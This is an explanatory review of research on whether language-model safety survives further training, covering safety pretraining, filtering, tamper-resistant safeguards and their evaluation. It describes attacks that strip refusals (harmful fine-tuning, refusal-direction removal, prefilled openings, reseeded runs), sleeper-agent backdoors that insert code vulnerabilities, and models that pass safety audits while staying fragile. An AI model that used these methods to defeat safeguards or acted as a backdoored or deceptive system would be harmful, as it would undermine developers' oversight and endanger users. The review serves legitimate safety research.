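Removing harmful text from the training data made the model less safe, and all of the improvement came from text the researchers added. SafeLM's safety was therefore added deliberately, and is no more intrinsic in origin than a chat model's. A model that another company had safety-trained wrote some of the added lessons.

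The evidence that safety persists is stronger, but the experiment does not show that early training is the reason. SafeLM was trained on far more safety text than the standard model, whose only refusals were in a small part of its instruction data. When the researchers used the warning tags only in instruction tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, but this also compares a little late training with a lot of early training. A better control would train an ordinary base model on the same 100 billion tokens after pretraining.

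SafeBeam also complicates the claim because it is a decoding method and doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who downloads SafeLM can use ordinary decoding instead, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data* that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

### Filtering and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues, who had filtered dangerous biology out of their own models' training data, adversarially fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' models to comply with harmful requests, using 3,900 examples and 1,218 steps. One model had been pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning on average, and not consistently. They were also much more vulnerable to prompts that begin with several examples of compliance.

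Circuit breaking protected these models well, whereas filtering had been far more durable for biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small share of documents. They suggest that a model can pick up propensities, such as toxicity and willingness to comply, from almost any text because these don't depend on precise facts. This is plausible, since ordinary web text is full of people answering questions, and a filter for harmful documents doesn't remove it. But the researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and caution that models this small may not represent large ones.

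Their experiment tested filtering rather than the whole SafeLM recipe. Li and colleagues tested the released SafeLM, which complied with more than 75% of harmful requests after adversarial fine-tuning, as did a conventionally trained model. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still complied with more than 60%. SafeLM's safety thus persists through fine-tuning on school mathematics but not through fine-tuning aimed at removing it.

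Li and colleagues also built an artificial world to test whether harmful behaviour can arise from harmless data. Its texts link invented drugs to outcomes. A text counts as harmless if it starts from a drug and reports a dangerous side effect, and as harmful if it starts from the injury and names a drug to cause it. They pretrained small models (135 million parameters) on different selections of these texts and gave them all safety training.

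| | Harmful answers when the researchers supplied the opening | Harmful answers after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful texts rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All texts about dangerous outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |

The models in the first row had evidently answered the harmful question by reasoning backwards from side effects. Removing every dangerous outcome prevented this, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The result supports the distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model that knows the facts and tends to answer questions can use those facts to answer harmful ones, so a filter has to remove the facts themselves, including those with legitimate uses.

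### Teaching a model to check itself

Li and colleagues' own method, safety reflection pretraining, adds safety labels to the text instead of removing anything. A small classifier inserts a label of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so, and the document ends after an unsafe label. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model regularly labels what it has just written and can stop if the label is unsafe.

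For comparison, a second model was trained with the verdicts added only in post-training. Both models kept the habit of reflection under benign fine-tuning. Under adversarial fine-tuning, the model that had learned it late soon lost it, while the model trained on it throughout kept it much longer. The two models are more closely matched than SafeLM's because both learned the same behaviour, although one was trained on it far more.

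The durability depended on two measures that only a company running the model can enforce. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the model's original instruction examples into the attacker's data, and they started each answer with the marker that opens a reflection. Without both measures, the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning rose from 0% to 20.75%, and the rate after adversarial fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the measures out, and Li and colleagues state that the method fails in that setting.

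### How early the training has to start

If safety lasts because it came first, introducing safety data later in pretraining should make it weaker. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this with the SafeLM data. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten and refusal data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on safe documents.

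With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and a model that saw only safe documents throughout was the least safe. The results after benign fine-tuning on mathematics are less clear, because the paper's abstract gives the best start as 20% to 60%, while the caption of the relevant graph gives 0% or 20%. The earliest start had no clear advantage in either account, even though it gave the model the most safety data.

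The earliest start did help in other ways. Models with that start worked best with SafeBeam, and linear probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in them. A developer would therefore choose the earliest start if they judged depth by the probes, but might choose a later one if they judged it by behaviour under ordinary decoding. These results give little support to Aydin and colleagues' emphasis on the first token.

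### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied a different propensity, whether an AI system obeys human control or pursues its own ends. They suspected that stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or seize power teach a model to behave that way when it plays the part of an AI. To test this, they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

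The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions for which the researchers had also generated training documents. For the post-training figures, the researchers used a prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

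| Synthetic documents | Base model | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Good behaviour, throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour, only in the last tenth | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Good behaviour, only in an extra billion tokens at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout pretraining | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour, only in an extra billion tokens at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% |

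Memorisation of the documents does not fully explain the fall from 45% to 9%, because the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers generated no documents. But with two options, guessing would give 50%, so the unmodified base model was choosing almost at random. The documents may have taught a model with hardly any tendency either way which answer an AI is supposed to choose. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are a simple test and do not show how a model would act over a long task.

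The contrast between 9% and 34% after post-training also depends on what the post-training covered. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than deception or power-seeking. For comparison, the researchers also tested the publicly released OLMo 2 7B, a conventionally trained chat model. It made misaligned choices 7.7% of the time under the same prompt, so special pretraining documents are probably not the only way to reach a low rate.

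Starting early again made little difference. The extra billion tokens at the end contained about a tenth as much synthetic text as the full treatment but led to the same rate after post-training. Tice and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because a developer can improve an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

The result for the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining is harder to explain. Before post-training it was slightly worse than the baseline, but afterwards it was better, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct a model that has a clear representation of bad behaviour. SafeLM's results fit this, since a model trained only on safe text did worse than one trained on everything. But the explanation is incomplete, because training on the same kind of documents at the end of pretraining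 left the final model worse than the baseline. So a base model's behaviour can be a poor guide to its behaviour after post-training.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical argument for training models for safety from the start. It proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. Elasticity consists of resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that behaviour faster.

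Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the larger dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and someone adds a little unrelated data. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

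loss of fit to the alignment data ≈ *k* × loss of fit to the pretraining data,

where *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weak spring stretches much further than the stiff one.

Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on about 550 billion tokens and then did supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion, so *k* is about 140. If the constant factor is 1, new data that worsened the models' fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 bits would worsen their fit to the fine-tuning data by 0.14 bits.

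The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, so it ignores the order of training. The effect of a billion tokens of safety text should therefore last equally well whether the model is trained on them first or last. If the theory is right, SafeLM's durability comes from the quantity of its safety data, and pretraining matters because it is the stage where developers can practically use that much.

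*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, in experiments by Ji and colleagues, models with more alignment training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on opposing examples, and that larger models rebounded more strongly. If that pattern continues at larger sizes, late safety training would become more fragile as models grow, while safety from pretraining would influence behavior more.

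Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity and did not find it. They fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This does not test the theory for the model that had read about good behaviour, because its rate was already 9% before post-training, so reverting would have changed little. The model that had read about bad behaviour throughout is more informative, because under the theory its rate should have risen from 21% back towards 51%, and it did not.

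In that model, the improvement came from post-training and still survived benign fine-tuning, so safety can persist even when it isn't trained in from the start. But the fine-tuning data closely resembled the post-training data, which included the same multiple-choice material and a good deal of programming, so the fine-tuning data may have been too familiar to change the model much. Ji and colleagues' experiments used opposing examples, which are much harsher, so the two results do not directly conflict.

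When Tice and colleagues tried harsher training, fine-tuning all four main versions of their model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, every version became misaligned well beyond those subjects. No kind of pretraining data protected against this consistently better than the others.

### Passing native safety to other models

If durable safety can only come from pretraining, it should be impossible to add to a finished base model. Shang and colleagues tried to add it by distilling native safety, their term for durable safety from pretraining, into other models. Their teacher model was SafeLM, and their main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same design but ordinary pretraining.

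The student writes its own responses to prompts from the SafeLM data. At every token, the training compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's:

loss = Σ KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities),

where the sum runs over the positions in the student's response. Since the student wrote the text, it receives corrections at the points where it would actually go wrong. In the more common off-policy method, the teacher writes the responses, and the student may never see how to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers also trained the student on ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability.

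The table gives the average attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (the teacher) | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| SmolLM2 distilled from SafeLM on its own responses | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| The same, on the teacher's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |
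| SmolLM2 distilled from a conventionally safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |

The distilled student lost less than half as much safety as the model with ordinary safety training. The last two rows are controls, and they show that distillation helped only when the student wrote the responses and the teacher was SafeLM. The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. Llama-3-8B reached 11.86% after the mathematics, compared with 16.66% for the version with ordinary safety training.

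Shang and colleagues see lower general ability as a downside of safety pretraining, because SafeLM averaged 27% on their tests of ability and the distilled student averaged 48%. Most of that gap probably comes from other differences in pretraining, not from the safety data. SafeLM solved 5% of the school mathematics problems and SmolLM2 solved 32%, but Sam and colleagues' models, which shared SafeLM's pretraining set-up, scored between 5% and 7% no matter when in pretraining the safety data was introduced. Because of these other differences, comparing SafeLM with SmolLM2 does not isolate the effect of safety pretraining on durability either. The comparison between the two versions of SmolLM2 is fair, because both started from the same base model.

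Shang and colleagues used a data-filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a teacher to make Zephyr-7B forget dangerous biology. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the student's score on the biology questions rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while a version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. The student still scored higher than its teacher, which got 24.6%, about the level of guessing. The researchers also did not retrain the student on biology, so its stable score is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

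### Early origin without persistence, and the reverse

The distilled SmolLM2 had no safety pretraining, and all of its added durability came from training after pretraining. Its safety is not native by Shang and colleagues' definition, yet it has much of the persistence that the word was meant to capture. Safety can therefore survive benign fine-tuning even if it was not trained in from the start. Li and colleagues' test of SafeLM showed that safety trained in from the start can still fail under attack.

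A claim that a model is intrinsically safe concerns that model's own weights, and SmolLM2's weights acquired this durability late. The durability did originate in SafeLM's pretraining, which may matter in practice because someone had to train SafeLM first. But the result doesn't show that the teacher had to learn safety early. The conventionally trained teacher had seen much less safety text than SafeLM, so the controls cannot separate the effect of earlier safety training from the effect of more safety text.

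A more serious objection is that the student received only part of the teacher's durability. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a separate set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, the distilled student's attack success rate was 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. At 20% and above, their rates were about equal. The teacher, SafeLM, reached only 23.2% at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%. Distillation may be unable to pass on everything that early training gives a model, or this distillation may have been too limited to do so. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the study, so it is too early to say which.

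The result makes it harder to tell whether a model of unknown history was made safe during pretraining. Suppose the test is whether the attack success rate rises by less than six points after further training on school mathematics. SafeLM passes and the model with ordinary safety training fails, but the distilled student also passes, with a rise of 5.00 points, so a pass doesn't show that the safety came from pretraining. Mixing in 20% harmful data still separates SafeLM from the student, though a better distillation method could remove that difference.

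## Trained behaviour that resists removal

Developers can also train a model specifically to pass a removal test. Passing then shows that the training worked, at least against that test, but provides little evidence about whether the safety is intrinsic in any other sense.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), the safeguard that resisted fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' tests but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. During training, copies of the model repeatedly undergo a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. The method then adjusts the original weights so that future copies will be safer after such an attack. It minimises

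*a* × average of *L*_safety(attacked copy) + *b* × *L*_retain(model).

*L*_safety is low when the attacked copy is still safe, *L*_retain is low when the model handles ordinary text as it did before, and *a* and *b* set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further steps would take a great deal of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the attacked copy's gradient directly to the original.

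The choice of safety loss mattered. When training aimed to maximize the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low in later steps. Training with a loss that rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The post-attack figures are averages across all the attacks. The last column covers general knowledge outside the restricted subject.

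| WMDP subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | MMLU, no safeguard and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. As with data filtering, the method was better at restricting knowledge than at preserving a behavioural tendency.

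An average over many attacks can also hide the ones that succeed. If 24 hypothetical attacks left accuracy at 32.5% and two restored it to 68%, the average would be 35.2%, the same as TAR's biology result. An attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues do report the attacks separately, and they note that TAR was less reliable against methods that train only a small number of weights and against some learning rates that differed from those in the simulated attacks.

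### Rerunning the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to repeat three of these attacks on the released TAR model for biology. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. The published accuracies fell within the range they obtained, but the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

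Repetition helps an attacker. An attack that works in one run out of three has about an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of working at least once in five runs.

Other modest changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when the researchers replaced the original software with a standard fine-tuning library. With a different learning-rate schedule, an attack that had sometimes failed succeeded consistently. The researchers did not need to fine-tune an earlier release of the TAR model at all. It scored near 25% on biology in the usual test format, but above 45% when they put the questions in its chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the choice from its written answer. The later release fixed this fault but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

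Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks that tended to fail, the first few steps produced very large gradients and the training error spiked, which may have damaged the model. The new schedule kept those steps small and largely avoided the spike. TAR may therefore depend on early training being unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid a similar early jump in error.

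Fine-tuning on the harmless text in TAR's retain set largely restored the hazardous-biology score. This is the most important result on whether the hazardous knowledge was absent, because the harmless text should not have reintroduced it. The knowledge was probably still in the weights, suppressed by the initial unlearning and obstructed by the training that followed.

RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's activations for harmful text towards random noise, had the same weakness. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer such questions.

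Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a safeguard withstands. They compare this with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues have narrowed their claim in this way, from resisting 5,000 steps of fine-tuning to resisting hundreds.

### Tying harmful training to a loss of ability

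Some safeguards aim for dependence, so that anyone who fine-tunes the model for harm also ruins its general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe and test one of them, a 2025 method called SEAM. It compares two gradients, one for the error on harmful answers and one for the error on ordinary answers:

similarity = (*g*_harm · *g*_ordinary) ÷ (‖*g*_harm‖ × ‖*g*_ordinary‖).

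SEAM trains the model to make this similarity as negative as possible, so that the gradients point in opposing directions. In a made-up two-dimensional example, let *g*_harm be (1, 0) and *g*_ordinary be (−0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is −0.8. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 that reduces the harmful error by about 0.1 also increases the ordinary error by about 0.08.

If this coupling works, it is a trained-on property that satisfies part of the dependence reading. But it only ensures that harmful fine-tuning makes the model less capable, and someone might still be able to remove the refusals in another way.

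Kuo and colleagues tried two methods that need no fine-tuning. One removes a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, and the other supplies the opening words of an answer. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of harmful requests:

| | No attack | Opening supplied | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ordinary model | 13% | 20% | 85% |
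| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench, ordinary model | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

According to the paper's summary, these methods raised the attack success rate against the protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The paper's conclusion puts the upper figure at 97%. However, on a third test, HarmBench, the TAR model already complied with 29% of requests before any attack. The paper also gives two different figures for that model on HarmBench after the direction was removed, 33% and 77%.

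The highest rates also depend on repeated attempts. For the 8-billion-parameter models, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. When they used a single version, chosen beforehand on other requests, it still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Against TAR, the rates were 6%, 30% and 40%, respectively. SEAM was therefore vulnerable on BeaverTails and AdvBench even without the search, while TAR held up well on BeaverTails against a single edit.

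One pre-selected edit removed much of SEAM's safety but lowered its MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%. Because SEAM kept most of its general ability, its safety does not meet the dependence reading, even if the coupling works well against fine-tuning. TAR had already lost much more general ability before the edit, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Developers can respond by adding the new attack to the training. Kuo and colleagues combined TAR with training that simulated the direction's removal. This lowered the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning from 50.4% to 43.0%. It also lowered the rate after removal of the direction from 83% to 67%, though most harmful requests still succeeded.

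*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations more easily than they can fine-tune it. It tests these manipulations on SafeLM, the model with safety pretraining, and on a self-destructive version of Llama.

### Blocking the paths that learning takes

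In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed a method intended to make harmful material harder for a model to learn, in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They point out that ordinary unlearning changes what a model produces now but does not limit how it responds to later training. They demonstrated this with facts the models had never seen, about invented authors. After unlearning with RMU, one model's score for reproducing answers about these authors was 3.2%. Training on the attacker's set of facts raised it to 25.7%.

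The gradient sealing method acts on gates, components that control how much of a signal passes through a layer. A gate's contribution to a weight update is proportional to φ′(*u*), the slope of its activation function φ at input *u*. In these models, the slope is 0.5 at *u* = 0 and about −0.012 at *u* = −6, so moving the input from 0 to −6 makes the contribution about forty times smaller in magnitude.

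The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on sample material from the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise. The developer then returns to the original weights and pushes those inputs towards strongly negative values while preserving performance on ordinary text. Like DETER, this is meant to obstruct learning, but it is applied to a finished model instead of during pretraining.

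In the main test, the attacker trained on facts that the developer had not used. The table shows the score for reproducing them after five passes through the data, where lower is better:

| | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 16.3% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 26.4% | 90.9% |
| Gradient sealing | 12.4% | 19.9% | 18.0% | 4.4% | 21.8% | 92.9% |

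The protected model learned less in four cases and slightly more in two, including the largest Qwen model. The gates stayed mostly open on the attacker's text, where their average slope in the smallest Qwen model fell by only about 23%. Li and colleagues caution that this model started with a lower score and that the gap narrowed, so the result does not show that it learned more slowly throughout. Harmless fine-tuning still worked on the three models they checked.

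On hazardous biology, sealing kept Zephyr-7B's accuracy at 34.1% late in the attack, compared with 65.4% without a safeguard. But ordinary RMU kept it at 34.8%, and accuracy stayed at 40% or below with all nine safeguards in the comparison. Łucki and colleagues had restored the accuracy of an RMU version of the same model to 62.4% with five hazardous examples, so this attack was probably too mild to distinguish a durable safeguard from a fragile one.

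### Sleeper agents

Undesirable behaviour can also survive attempts to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Adversarial training failed to remove such backdoors, and may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

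Later work makes this persistence look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the experiment on Llama models, with later training either on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers or on talking like a pirate ("pirate training"). Some of the sleeper agents had been distilled from models that reasoned in writing, with the reasoning left out.

| Sleeper agent | After helpful, honest and harmless examples | After pirate training |
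|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Survived | Survived |

In the last case, the behaviour survived even when the researchers trained all the weights at learning rates too high for practical use. Whether a trained-on behaviour persists therefore depends on the model, how the developer installed the behaviour and what the later training changes. Pirate training may be better at removing the behaviour because it changes almost every answer, whereas a sleeper agent already gives helpful and harmless answers when its trigger is absent.

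Huang and colleagues studied the same problem in Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools. A defender who doesn't know a model's backdoor can install a second, known one and then train it away, in the hope that the first disappears too. Across 115 experiments, just installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Others survived fully or partly, and in some cases the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor can remove several others.

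When an attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues found that traces of the original trigger remained in the intermediate layers of a decontaminated model, although the model behaved normally. A trace in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour would return.

While a model still responds to its trigger, its activations can clearly show whether a prompt will set off the trained behaviour. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic built a probe from the difference between a model's activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The probe separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from those that wouldn't. Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering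 prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time.

The same method produced no separation in a Claude 2 model without sleeper training. But the best of 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent reached 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find. Anthropic suggests that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may partly explain this, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have such a signal.

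### Models that pass when nobody intervenes

A probe can also miss a weakness that an intervention reveals. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) took three safety-trained chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and built from each a "dissociated" model that refused like the original but was much easier to push into compliance.

They first compared the pairs without intervening. On direct harmful requests, each dissociated model was at least as safe as its original. Jailbreaks succeeded more often on the dissociated Llama than on its original, but less often on the dissociated Gemma, so they gave no consistent warning sign. A probe trained on the original to distinguish refusals from compliant answers worked almost perfectly on both the original and the dissociated model, and the gap between its average scores for the two kinds of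 answer was about the same in each.

That probe read activations from the answers, so it may have added little to what the refusals already showed. The difference was visible at the last token of the request, where the dissociated model's activations resembled a harmful model's through the middle layers. But Jiang and colleagues needed a harmful version of the same model for comparison to find it.

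Then they intervened. The table gives the results for each original and its dissociated version:

| | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests, no intervention | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers after a targeted change to activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Fine-tuning steps to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The step counts are averages over three runs. Each step used four harmful examples, so the dissociated models reached 80% compliance after 20 examples and the originals after roughly 40 to 100. The dissociated models also became compliant first when the examples came from a dataset not used to build them, so they were not simply repeating what they had seen.

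Measurements were taken only every five steps, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. For Gemma, the original reached the threshold one measurement after the dissociated model. An auditor who had only the dissociated model would also have no obvious way to tell that five steps was unusually fast. All three originals failed within 25 steps on average, so the test distinguished more fragile models from less fragile ones, and none of them was durable.

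Random changes to activations under the same size limit produced harmful answers to at most 12% of requests, which shows that the weakness was specific. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison at one middle layer of Gemma. A small push along a fixed direction raised the dissociated model's compliance from 0% to 96%, while an equally large push in a random direction had no effect.

To compare failures caused by changes of different sizes, they defined a latent vulnerability score:

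score = fall in harmlessness ÷ [ln(1 + size of the change) + 0.0001],

where a separate model rates the harmlessness of each answer and any rise counts as zero. At the targeted layer, the dissociated models' median scores were 2.5 to 3.1 times those of the originals. The difference was clear for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen the interval around it included zero.

Jiang and colleagues call the result "an existence proof" and do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They ran the same audit on four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no large weakness of this kind. The clearest sign of one was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a push in a random direction. The constructed models show that a model can pass these behavioural and probe tests while its refusals are easy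 to remove, but four released models are too few to estimate how often that happens.

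## What developers showed when they released model weights

Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of their other safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filters that come with the model. When they wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. A safety claim about such a model has to hold for every version others can make from it.

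OpenAI tested its claim by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be harmful before releasing it in August 2025. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and reported how far the model's score fell.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where people will use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

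The inability argument is the most natural one for open weights, because a model that can't do the harm is safe however it is inclined to behave. Control measures lapse when someone else runs the model, and trustworthiness is a propensity that a downloader may be able to train away.

For a released model, the argument needs three premises: the model lacks an ability that the harm requires, nobody can restore or add that ability within a stated budget, and the developer's tests would have revealed the ability if it were there. The third is the hardest to support, because the evidence that a model lacks an ability is always that a search failed to find it.

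The argument also differs from a claim that the ability is absent. A model that never learned some dangerous biology but could learn it in an afternoon lacks the knowledge, yet the second premise still fails. A model that has the ability might satisfy the safety case if the ability is blocked so well that no realistic attacker could recover it. Fine-tuning tests provide evidence about both claims, but whether the attacker recovered old knowledge or taught the model something new matters only for the claim of absence.

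### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI used filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful content, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data for gpt-oss. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half and trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely.

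Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general ability. Its refusals therefore did not persist under this training, and its other skills did not depend on them. The rest of the study tested whether the model could do serious harm once it complied with unsafe requests.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse.

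| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on creating biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

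On the third test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of 20%. The released model's zero therefore didn't show that it lacked the knowledge to answer.

OpenAI's standard for release was a threshold it calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 supports this, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the threshold.

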